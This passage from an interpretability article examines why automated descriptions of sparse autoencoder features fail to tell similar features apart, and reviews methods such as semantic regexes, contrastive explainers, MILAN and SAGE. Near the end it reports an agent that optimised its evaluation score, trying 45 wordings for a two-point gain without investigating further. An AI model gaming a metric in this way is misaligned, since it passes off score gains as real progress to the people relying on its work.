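However, a low rate in a small sample can go with many collisions in the full dictionary. If the 113 features were a random sample, the average feature in the dictionary would have the same description as about

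$$16{,}383 \times \frac{2}{6{,}328} \approx 5$$

others. With only two matching pairs to go on, the true number could easily be below one or close to twenty. The sample wasn't random either, since Haldar and colleagues chose features that tracked the quality of summaries, so the calculation mainly shows how little can be concluded from 111 different descriptions out of 113.

Descriptions can also differ in wording but be too similar to tell features apart. When Haldar and colleagues sorted the features by topic, 36 of the 140 had descriptions about numbers or quantities and 21 about code or markup. It makes sense that many features are about numbers, because the researchers recorded the model's activity just before it gave a score. The descriptions include "ratings and scores", "rating scales 1-10 or 1-5" and "numerical rating '3'". An exact-match count treats these as three different descriptions,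 but they give a reader no good way to tell which of the features is active on "I'd give this film three out of five".

### Semantic regexes and repeated labelling

Descriptions can differ in wording by chance, so the significance of a low rate of exact matches depends on how consistently an explainer words its descriptions. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this consistency in *Semantic Regexes* while testing a more formal language for descriptions.

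Their language takes its name from regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. It has three basic elements:

- A symbol matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A lexeme matches the different forms of a word, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches a category of meaning, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

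An explainer can put these elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or restrict it to a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that is active on times followed by "p.m.", and `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` would match "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". Boggust and colleagues developed the language by reading thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding an element whenever they found a recurring pattern that the language couldn't express. They stopped once it could describe every feature they had examined.

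The context element could separate the earlier examples F1 (active on plural nouns in mathematical prose) and F3 (active on plural nouns in any text). But the explainer would have to infer that the context matters, and it receives excerpts for only one feature at a time, as in the usual procedure.

To test whether the restricted language makes descriptions less accurate, Boggust and colleagues compared it with two common methods of writing descriptions in ordinary English. One gives the explainer a list of tokens with an activation value for each, and the other gives it normal text with the active tokens marked. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged the descriptions in all three cases. The test covered 100 features per layer from one dictionary for GPT-2 and two for Gemma 2 2B.

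The three methods got similar scores. To pass a stricter test, semantic regexes had to score no more than 5% worse than English descriptions. They passed on clarity, which measures whether a judge can use the description to write text that activates the feature, in all three dictionaries. They passed on detection only for GPT-2. So the claim that semantic regexes are as accurate as English descriptions is well supported for clarity and somewhat less so for the other measures.

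Twenty-four AI experts also tested the descriptions. For each of 12 features, a participant read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. The score was the highest activation among the first three phrases minus the activation on the fourth. Semantic regexes scored at least as well as English descriptions for 9 of the 12 features.

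The English descriptions sometimes contained misleading details. One feature activates on variants of "expected to", and its English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A participant therefore thought that a sentence about someone not knowing the meaning of "expected to" would not activate the feature, but it did so strongly. The semantic regexes were sometimes too brief. A feature for days of the week activates most when the day is part of a full sentence, but people who read `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote just "Monday", which activated it only slightly.

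The most useful experiment on collisions tested consistency. Boggust and colleagues took five random features from each layer of GPT-2 and had each method describe every feature five times, each time from a different random sample of the texts that activate it. They measured how often the descriptions of the same feature were identical. The table also gives the descriptions' typical length, which they measured on a larger set of features.

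| Method | Median length | Identical descriptions of the same feature |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic regexes | 41 characters | 33.6% |
| English, from lists of tokens and activations | 55 characters | 12.2% |
| English, from text with active tokens marked | 139 characters | 0.0% |

The second English method, which is based on Paulo and colleagues' procedure, never gave the same description twice, even though the feature hadn't changed. Suppose a dictionary contained 100 pairs of features with exactly the same behaviour. At these rates, a search for identical descriptions would find about 34 of the pairs if the descriptions were semantic regexes, 12 with the first English method and none with the second. The second English method's descriptions, which are the longest, would then seem to separate the features perfectly.

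The test doesn't show why the descriptions varied. The explainer may have described the same pattern in different words, or it may have described different patterns found in different samples. In the second case, even a method that recognised paraphrases would count the descriptions as different. The experiment was also small and covered only GPT-2. None of the three methods produced the 113 Gemma 3 descriptions, which are much shorter than 139 characters, so it isn't known how often Gemini would have produced the same description again.

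Two features of Pythia 70M have nearly the same description on Neuronpedia. The one in layer 4 is described as "negative contractions and their implications in sentences", and the one in layer 0 as "negative contractions indicating the absence or denial of something". A search for identical descriptions would miss this pair. GPT-4o-mini wrote both from lists of tokens and activations, the method that produced different descriptions of the same feature about 88% of the time, so the difference in wording is not evidence that the features differ.

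The two features differ, though, in ways that neither description mentions. In samples of about 4.2 million tokens from the same collection of text, the layer 0 feature is active on 0.81% of tokens and the layer 4 feature on only 0.22%. If both samples are typical, at least 70% of the tokens that activate the first do not activate the second. The features also affect the output differently. The layer 4 feature promotes words such as "contain", "exist" and "anymore", which often come after "doesn't" or "don't". The layer 0 feature most strongly promotes "wolf" and "'t", which have no obvious connection.

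### Why counting strings can mislead in both directions

Counting identical descriptions understates the problem for the "negative contractions" features, but it can also overstate it. Boggust and colleagues found two features in different layers of Gemma 2 2B that both activate on the token "Advertisement". Their English descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but their semantic regexes were identical, `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. By McCann's measure, the semantic regexes are worse here because they give both features the same description. Boggust and colleagues consider them better because the features seem redundant and the matching descriptions make this easy to see.

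Which view is right depends on what the descriptions are for. Giving features with the same function the same name helps someone who wants to simplify a circuit, but someone who wants to switch off one of the two features needs to tell them apart, and neither the shared name nor the English wording helps much with that. McCann accepts that some collisions may be harmless because the network represents the same concept in several layers, but the count doesn't separate these from the harmful ones.

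A more consistent explainer tends to produce more collisions, where distinct features share a description, without making the descriptions less informative. Asking an explainer for longer and more varied descriptions will reduce collisions even if the descriptions contain no more information about the features. It is therefore risky to compare collision rates between labelling methods or to use a low rate as a target.

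*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) dealt with a simpler version of this problem when it matched individual units of image-recognition networks to visual concepts from a fixed list. Because several units could match the same concept, it counted "unique detectors", the number of different concepts with at least one matching unit. The equivalent figures here are 235 labels for 722 features and 111 descriptions for 113. With a fixed list, two units that match the same concept get the same label, so differences in wording can't hide a collision, but the list may not contain the concept that would separate them. Free text isn't limited to a list, but two features that match the same concept can get differently worded descriptions, which hides the collision. Semantic regexes are somewhere in between.

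For free text, a better count would compare meanings, but this requires a threshold for how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same. An explainer could help set the threshold by describing every feature twice, from separate samples of text, which would show how much descriptions of the same feature vary. If the descriptions of two different features are at least as similar as two descriptions of one feature, a reader can't tell from them that the features differ. The comparison of Llama descriptions by He and colleagues did consider meaning, but its measure is only relative, so it can rank explainers but can't show how many features have descriptions that a reader couldn't tell apart.

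## Why a dictionary contains features that are hard to tell apart

SAE training rewards a dictionary for rebuilding a layer's activity accurately with little total activation, and a dictionary can do both with eleven features for San Francisco or two copies of the same feature. Training doesn't aim to make each feature respond to a clearly separate kind of text, which would let a good explainer give each one a different description. As a result, some features differ in ways that are easy to put into words, some in ways that are hard to describe, and some hardly differ at all.

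### Larger dictionaries divide concepts

Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the smallest of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. The new features have directions close to the original's but represent more specific concepts. The description "San Francisco" would probably fit all eleven, so an explainer that was precise enough for the smallest dictionary may be too vague to tell features apart in the largest.

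Larger dictionaries also contain features for concepts that smaller ones lack. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared dictionaries of 768 to about 98,000 features for one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was at most 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. About 35% of the features in the larger dictionaries were new, and the rest were either the same as a feature in the smaller dictionary or a split version of one. For example, a weekday feature in the smallest dictionary was split into separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a much larger one.

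Bussmann and Leask also took features from a dictionary of 1,536 features and added them one at a time to the dictionary of 768. Of the 657 features that were new to the smaller dictionary, 628 made it more accurate. Of the 879 that were similar to its existing features, 598 made it less accurate, because it already represented the same information. Split features mostly help by reducing the penalty on total activation.

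Suppose a token's activity is the sum of two directions at right angles, one for San Francisco and one for tourism, each with strength 1. Two separate features would reconstruct it with a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature for tourism in San Francisco, with a direction halfway between the two, would reconstruct it equally well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.4. If the combination is common enough, training will tend to give it its own feature.

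The same saving can leave gaps in a general feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short". A different feature is active on "short". Its direction includes only a little of the "starts with S" direction, but it is active about five times as strongly as the general feature normally is, so it supplies about as much first-letter information. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. Because "short" always starts with "s", one feature can represent both the word and its first letter, and the general feature can stay inactive.

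Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they reproduced it with four artificial features. When the four were active independently, an SAE recovered each of them. When one was active only if another was too, the SAE's version of the more general feature stopped activating when both were active. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token.

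Splitting and absorption cause different problems for descriptions. One split that Chanin and colleagues found produced separate features for tokens starting with a capital "L" and a lower-case "l", which a few words can distinguish. But an accurate description of the "starts with S" feature would have to list "short" and any other exceptions, because a reader couldn't guess them from a rule. If two layers each had a "starts with S" feature with different exceptions, their descriptions would differ only in those lists.

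SAEs can split a continuous concept into many features with no natural boundaries between them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. Each point has only two coordinates, but the loss kept falling as the SAEs divided the circle among dozens of features, each active on a shorter arc. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), an SAE has to split a concept to reconstruct activity accurately if the concept has more dimensions than the number of features allowed to be active together.

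*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activity for ages, temperatures, days and colours forms smooth curves and surfaces. SAE features tend to cover overlapping patches of these shapes, dividing some areas more finely than necessary and covering others with several redundant features. The explainer might describe each temperature patch only as "temperature". Adding numerical ranges could distinguish these patches if someone measured where each begins and ends, but many shades of colour have no agreed names.

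### Five coffee features in one layer

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* also reports how strongly each of the five coffee features in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 responds to the lists of terms written for the other four. The full results show how the features differ. Each row is a feature and each column is a list, with the descriptions shortened.

| Feature | Drinks list | General list | Experiences list | Cafés list | Culture list |
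|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| Coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
| Coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

The most obvious difference, which the descriptions don't indicate, is how broadly the features respond. The general, experiences and cafés features respond to all five lists, while the drinks and culture features respond weakly to most of them and not at all to one.

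Two of the descriptions seem to be swapped. The experiences feature responds most to the drinks list and least to its own, while the drinks feature responds most to the experiences list. With ten terms per list, this could be a coincidence.

The paper suggests that the five features come from a single coffee cluster that split. This is plausible, but the researchers used dictionaries of only one size, so they couldn't check whether a smaller dictionary has one coffee feature in place of the five.

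Other coffee features differ in which individual words activate them. One in layer 27, described as "words related to coffee", was active on "frappuccino" and "arabica" but on none of the other coffee terms in the test. Only five of the coffee features in the whole model were active on "macchiato". These differences are easy to list but don't correspond to any obvious distinction between kinds of coffee.

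### Near-duplicates and feature sharding

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes an ideal dictionary in which each feature represents one concept and each concept has one feature. A dictionary with more features than the layer has concepts can't meet this standard, because the extra features must either stay unused or repeat a concept. But the number of concepts depends on how finely we divide them. Features for capital "L" and lower-case "l" are redundant if the concept is the letter, but not if upper and lower case count as separate concepts.

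Zhang and Wang looked for redundancy in more than 600 SAEs by searching for pairs of features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They compared decoders rather than encoders partly because, they argue, training already discourages similar encoders. Two features that are always active together with the same strength could be merged into one that would rebuild the activity equally well with a lower training penalty.

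That argument doesn't apply to exact copies when the penalty is on total strength. One feature with strength 1 contributes the same as two copies with strength ½ each, and the penalty is the same, so removing the copy doesn't directly lower the training loss. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, a copy is a disadvantage because it takes a place that another feature could use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible causes of duplication: weak pressure towards sparsity, unbalanced training data, and training that settles on a poor solution.

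Redundancy was most common among the dominant features, which account for the largest share of total activation on average. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Researchers are especially likely to come across these features when they analyse what a model is doing.

However, the two features in many of these pairs contribute similar patterns but can respond to different inputs. Redundant pairs in the most dominant quarter had an average encoder similarity of 0.428, compared with 0.661 in the other three quarters. Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for pairs that have nearly the same decoder direction but different encoders, and are active in largely separate places. For instance, an SAE might have several features for colour, each active only in a particular grammatical or social context.

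They found a real example in a TopK SAE for Pythia 160M. One feature is active on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose" and the ending "'s". Their decoder similarity is 0.74, but their encoder similarity is only 0.21. In the sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, and both were active together only 7 times. Adding either direction to the model's activations still changed its output in nearly the same way. A description of the inputs can easily separate these two features, but a description of their effects might not. F1 and F2, the earlier features for plural nouns in mathematical prose and in recipes, would also be shards if they had nearly the same decoder direction.

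Sharding accounts for only some of the pairs with similar decoder directions. In about 21.5% of these pairs, the two features were active in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one feature was active almost only where the other was. Absorption, which leaves a general feature active in only some of its cases, could fit this pattern only if the overlap is incomplete. The remaining 63% or so fitted neither pattern. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so "redundant" covers many pairs that are far from identical. Still, features with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

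### The same concept in several layers

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so information from one layer usually remains available in the next. Each layer has a separate SAE that has to represent this information again, which helps explain why the "plural nouns" features appear at so many sites.

Features for the same concept in different layers can still behave differently. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a feature in layer 17 is described as being about coffee's origins, effects and cultural significance. It is active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Context makes little difference to the general coffee feature in layer 18. The coffee features in later layers also tend to be more strongly active.

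A crosscoder, as Barez and colleagues explain, learns one dictionary for several layers together, which avoids some of the repetition between layers. Each feature has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for every layer, so a concept that persists through ten layers can have one feature and one description instead of ten. A crosscoder can still learn two features that behave differently but that an explainer describes in the same way.

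### Dictionaries from different training runs

An SAE starts training from random values, which affect the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They used an algorithm to match the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one, maximizing the average similarity between partners. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity above 0.7 in each.

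Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and dictionaries of about 32,000 for Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries had less in common.

Paulo and Belrose also compared descriptions. The table gives shortened versions for four pairs of features, with detection scores in brackets.

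| Similarity | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Adverbs that express frequency (0.94) | Adverbs indicating frequency (0.99) |
| 0.75 | Percent symbols marking proportions or rates (0.95) | A percentage symbol denoting a proportion (0.97) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated geographical or institutional references, usually in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country name in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | Characters embedded within a larger word (0.56) |

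The matched features, in the first two rows, have almost the same descriptions, as they should. The unmatched ones have unrelated descriptions, and their scores differ partly because Paulo and Belrose looked for pairs with a high score in the first dictionary and a low one in the second, to show that a feature can have a good description even if it doesn't appear in another run. Across the whole dictionary, features that appeared in more runs had higher scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well.

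The table also shows two features in the first dictionary with overlapping descriptions. The description about legal citations in the third row would also fit the Supreme Court feature in the fourth, because a country name is a geographical reference. Neither feature has a match in the second dictionary, which evidently divides this kind of text differently.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) studied these differences with 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test used only decoder directions. Most features fell into two groups, one that reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller one that reappeared in almost none.

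Descriptions of stable and unstable features tended to use different words. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of descriptions of unstable features and 32.0% of descriptions of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with an accuracy of 0.88. So descriptions can indicate what kind of feature they belong to, even when they don't identify the exact feature.

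The individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the layer's activity. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, where SAEs found the right region but not the individual features that had generated the data. In such a region, the boundary between two features may depend more on the random seed than on anything in the language model, and it may not correspond to any concept.

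A label from one run may not apply to any feature in the next, although someone who works with only one dictionary doesn't have to distinguish its features from those of another run. The seed also complicates comparisons between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may make features in neighbouring layers look more alike than they otherwise would.

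### Duplicates, fine distinctions and differences without a wording

Two features that share a description may be true duplicates, with nearly the same encoder direction and nearly the same decoder direction. They are then active on the same texts and contribute the same pattern, so the shared description is correct. Researchers can check for duplicates without descriptions, but they need to compare more than the decoder directions, because the features for "the" and for possessives would look fairly similar if only those were compared.

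Other features differ in ways that words could express. Short descriptions would distinguish features for capital and lower-case "L", for separate days of the week, and for plural nouns in algebra and in recipes. The drinks feature in layer 18 could also have a better description, since it responds to words that follow "cup of" or "drank". Collisions between features like these are labelling failures that better evidence or instructions could prevent.

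Some features also differ in ways that nobody has words for. These differences may include the exceptions left by absorption, the patches of a continuous concept, and the boundaries that change with the random seed. A list of activating texts can record such a difference, but it isn't enough to predict whether a feature will be active on a new text. For example, knowing that a feature is active on "frappuccino" and "arabica" but not "latte" is little help in predicting whether it will be active on "mocha".

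Even when a feature seems impossible to tell apart from others in words, a description that does so may exist that nobody has found yet. For example, one Llama feature is described as responding to the word "Morocco" and related concepts, but it is also active on "morsel" and "morals". All three words contain "mor", which the description misses. For continuous concepts, Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of features instead of interpreting each one separately. An explainer could then describe a feature as one of several that together represent temperature, which would be accurate even if no phrase could separate it from the others.

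## How the labelling step loses differences, and methods that keep them

F1 is active on plural nouns in mathematical prose, and F2 on plural nouns in recipes. A few words are enough to state this difference, but an explainer can still describe both as "plural nouns". For a label to include the difference, the excerpts have to contain it, the explainer has to treat it as part of the pattern, and the final wording has to mention it. Researchers have tried to improve each of these stages, but mostly to make descriptions of individual features more accurate. Only one of the methods below was published with a measurement of how well its descriptions separate different features.

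### Which excerpts the explainer receives

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing excerpts on a test set of more than 500 features: taking the excerpts with the strongest activations, sampling randomly from all activating excerpts, and taking a stratified sample with equal numbers from each tenth of the activation distribution. The random and stratified samples led to nearly the same scores, both with a median detection score of 0.74. This is expected, because each tenth contains the same number of excerpts, so a random sample is spread fairly evenly across them. The strongest excerpts led to a slightly lower median of 0.72.

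The medians differ only slightly, but scores for individual features can differ more. One feature responds to "buffer" and similar words. The explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, when it was given the feature's strongest excerpts. It also mentioned zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy when it was given excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths. The narrower description had a detection score of 0.74 and the broader one 0.93. Descriptions based on the strongest excerpts were generally better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the weak activations.

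For another feature, sampling from the whole range worked badly. The strongest excerpts were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the resulting description scored 0.89. With excerpts from the whole range, the explainer instead described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. It would also fit a great many other features, and such descriptions lead to collisions. Paulo and colleagues warn that stratified samples can make descriptions too broad.

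Using the strongest excerpts doesn't reliably prevent collisions either. Suppose F3, which is active on plural nouns in any text, is most active in recipes. An explainer that receives only its strongest excerpts may describe it too narrowly, as "plural nouns in recipes", which is the right description for F2. The two features would then share a description.

More excerpts of the same kind help only a little. The median detection score rose from 0.71 with 10 excerpts to 0.74 with 40, and was 0.73 with 60. For F1, every additional excerpt fits both "plural nouns" and "plural nouns in mathematical prose", so the explainer can still choose the first description however many excerpts it is given. Beyond a certain point, a better explainer didn't help much either. Descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person all had median detection scores of 0.74 or 0.75.

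The format of the excerpts can also hide the difference. Each excerpt has only 32 tokens, and Paulo and colleagues expect their method to do poorly on features that depend on longer contexts. A passage such as "the elements in each row" may come from a textbook on matrices, but a short excerpt may not show this. The brackets also draw attention to the active tokens instead of the text around them. In one variant of the prompt, the explainer first lists some of the bracketed words and then looks for patterns in the surrounding text. This step seems likely to help find the context that separates F1 from F2, but it hardly changed the scores, so Paulo and colleagues left it out to save time and computation. They scored each description only on its own feature, and didn't measure whether any of these choices helped a judge tell similar features apart.

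### Adding texts that do not activate the feature

In the usual procedure, the explainer has no examples of text on which the feature is inactive. It could still work out that F1 is limited to mathematics by considering which texts are missing. Suppose one in twenty plural nouns on the web is in mathematical prose. If F1 were active on all plural nouns, the chance that 40 randomly chosen excerpts would all be mathematical would be (1/20)⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁵². But the explainer's only task is to state what the excerpts have in common, and "plural nouns" is a correct answer.

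Inactive texts make the limit easier to see if they are well chosen. Random texts would work for F1, because many of them would contain a plural noun. They would be much less useful for the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", because few of them contain "stop". Paulo and colleagues point out, in discussing how to score descriptions, that random texts can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context. An explainer given random texts for comparison could therefore describe the "stop" feature as "the word 'stop'" without being shown any evidence against that description.

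EleutherAI's software library Delphi, which grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work, includes a "contrastive explainer" meant to discourage descriptions that also fit texts on which the feature is inactive. It uses a small embedding model to find non-activating texts whose embeddings are close to those of the activating ones, then puts both kinds in the same prompt. In the example settings, the explainer receives up to 15 activating texts and 5 non-activating ones. For the "stop" feature, the non-activating texts might include "the bus will stop here", which would show that the word alone isn't enough to activate the feature.

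The method may work less well for F1. Texts with similar vectors tend to have similar topics, so the closest non-activating texts will probably be mathematical passages without plural nouns, such as "the root of the polynomial". These would show that a mathematical topic isn't enough to activate F1, but not that F1 is inactive on "onions", so the explainer could still answer "plural nouns". Excerpts that activate F2 would be a better contrast, because they contain the same kind of word in a different context. EleutherAI's documentation explains how to run the contrastive explainer but reports no results on how accurate its descriptions are or how well they separate features.

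People can make this comparison by reading the excerpts for two features side by side. In *DECODE* (2026), a study of how experts diagnose faulty descriptions, one expert compared two features that respond to words beginning with "sta". The first was active on words like "station", "static" and "Stanford", and seemed to cover every such word except "state". The second was active only on "state". The expert classified the pair as an incoherent split because the boundary between the features was arbitrary. Each description was faithful on its own, and the problem appeared only in the comparison. A reader couldn't tell from the first feature's excerpts alone that it excludes "state", because thousands of other words are missing from them too.

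### Penalising common descriptions

Even an explainer that considers both "plural nouns" and "plural nouns in mathematics" may prefer the first because people use it more often. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a method called MILAN that corrects for this preference. It labels neurons in image networks, but the same rule would work for text features. Let $E$ be a set of examples that activate a neuron and $d$ a possible description. The method chooses the description with the largest value of

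$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The first probability is the chance that a person would use $d$ for these examples, and the second is the chance that a person would use it for an arbitrary neuron. The difference between their logarithms is the pointwise mutual information of the description and the examples. It is high when the examples make $d$ much more likely than usual.

The table applies the rule to F1 using invented probabilities and base-2 logarithms. The last column uses a weaker version of the rule.

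| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Full penalty | One-fifth penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| "plural nouns in mathematics" | 0.08 | 0.0025 | 5.0 | −1.9 |
| "plural nouns in recipes" | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | −4.6 | −11.6 |

Without a penalty, "plural nouns" wins because it has the highest probability given the examples. With the full penalty, "plural nouns in mathematics" wins because the examples make it 32 times more likely than usual, but make "plural nouns" only 4 times more likely. The description about recipes is just as rare as the one about mathematics, but it loses because it doesn't fit the examples.

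In practice, the full penalty produced awkward phrases because it also discourages common words such as "the". The researchers therefore multiplied $\log p(d)$ by 0.2. With this weaker penalty, "plural nouns" again scores higher than the description about mathematics in this example. The description about mathematics is 20 times rarer, but this gives it an advantage of only 20^0.2, or about 1.8, which is too small to offset its being 2.5 times less likely given the examples. The weight would have to be above about 0.31 for the more specific description to score higher.

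The method also chooses only from 50 candidate descriptions to which a captioning model assigns high probability given the examples. If none of them mentions mathematics, the penalty can't add it. To train the models that estimate the two probabilities, the researchers collected about 60,000 descriptions from people, three for each of 20,000 neurons in seven image networks.

They then compared the method's descriptions with ones people had written for neurons in a network left out of the training. On four networks, agreement scores were between 0.31 and 0.38 with the penalty and between 0.27 and 0.34 without it. The penalty raised the score on all four, though by only 0.01 on one. Some descriptions were still vague, such as "similar color patterns". The higher scores show that the descriptions became more like human ones, but not necessarily better at telling neurons apart, because each person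 described a single neuron's examples without knowing which other neurons the description had to exclude.

The rule is closely related to descriptive resolution. Suppose $p(d)$ were the share of features in the dictionary with description $d$, and the explainer always gave a feature the same description. Then $p(d \mid E)$ would be 1 for that description, and if $n$ of the $N$ features shared it, its pointwise mutual information would be $\log_2(N/n)$ bits. The average of this value over all features is the descriptive resolution. In McCann's sample, the label "plural nouns" would score $\log_2(722/101)$, or about 2.8 bits, and a unique label would score about 9.5 bits.

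But MILAN's $p(d)$ comes from human descriptions of neurons in general, not from the other descriptions in the network being labelled. A phrase can be rare in general and still fit a hundred features in one dictionary. "Plural nouns in mathematics" would separate F1 from F2. But if the dictionary also had one feature for plural nouns in algebra and another for plural nouns in geometry, the rule could give all three mathematical features the same description, because it penalises common wording without comparing features with each other.

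### Testing descriptions on new texts

An explainer could also check a description by writing new text and measuring whether the feature is active. This test would show that "plural nouns" is too broad for F1, because a sentence like "the dogs chased the cats" would not activate the feature. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeats this kind of test automatically.

The system starts with the ten texts on which a feature is most active, and GPT-5 proposes four possible explanations. For each one, the system writes a test sentence, runs it through the model that contains the feature, and records the activation. It then accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries a different sentence. When every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or the system reaches its round limit, GPT-5 combines the accepted ones into a final description. The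 accepted explanations don't have to agree, so the description can include several meanings for one feature.

One feature in the language model Qwen3-4B was originally described as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The system tried "won't" and "don't", but neither activated the feature, so the final description covered only "can't". This description distinguishes the feature from those for "won't" or "don't", whereas the original would have fitted any feature for a negative contraction.

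The tests can also add exclusions to a description. One feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. The system tested "He turned the lock on the door", found no response, and added to the final description that ordinary uses of "lock" don't activate the feature. Another description covers the word "amnesty" but excludes "Amnesty International". These exclusions leave readers less to guess about a feature than "plural nouns" does for F3.

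Han and colleagues tested the system on ten features from each of four layers in three language models, and compared it with Neuronpedia-style descriptions that GPT-5 wrote in a single step. They measured generative accuracy, the share of texts written from a description that activate the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of the original ten examples. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy was 0.30 for the single-step descriptions and 0.59 for the system's. The difference was smaller on a version of the simulation score, 0.64 against 0.71. Both measures assess one feature at a time. Repeated testing probably makes descriptions more distinctive, as in the case of "can't", but Han and colleagues didn't compare features to check this.

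The outcome also depends on which sentences the system tries. It can easily discover that F1 is inactive outside mathematics, because almost any everyday sentence with a plural noun would show this. An isolated exception is harder to find. To discover that a feature for words beginning with "s" is inactive on "short", the system would have to try that word, and nothing in the existing examples suggests doing so.

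### An agent that matched Delphi but did not beat it

Parkhamchuk and Payne had less success with a similar idea in *Automating interpretability with agents*. They first read Delphi's descriptions of 50 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 unsatisfactory. Seven didn't capture the range of texts that activate the feature, seven described the feature's inputs when its effect on the output mattered more, three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong.

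They then gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for investigating features. It could look at examples from different parts of the activation range, write sentences to test an idea, change a feature's strength while the model generated text, and score its own descriptions. One feature seemed to respond to "video". Claude wrote sentences about music videos, which did not activate the feature, and concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

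The agent's descriptions still scored no better overall than Delphi's. Averaged over three kinds of score for 27 features, the agent reached 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%, and each had the best description for 13 features. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, while Delphi's original procedure cost $200 per million features. That makes the agent roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times as expensive, though the two used different language models. Labelling a dictionary of 34 million features with the agent would cost $13 million to $58 million.

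Part of the problem was that the agent optimised its score. In one case, after five rounds of tests, it tried 45 wordings to gain about two percentage points, without investigating further. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's, because the scoring method favoured that style. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description did better than both.

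Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked human experts to describe the 27 features. The experts' descriptions were meant to cover exceptions and effects on the output, but they averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%. The expert's description also included "thus far" and "to date", but scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the judge has trouble applying detailed descriptions, and that many features have no clean description. They call the evidence weak, which seems right for 27 features. The experts could also have been wrong about some of the features, though in Paulo and colleagues' comparison a person's descriptions scored about as well as those of language models.

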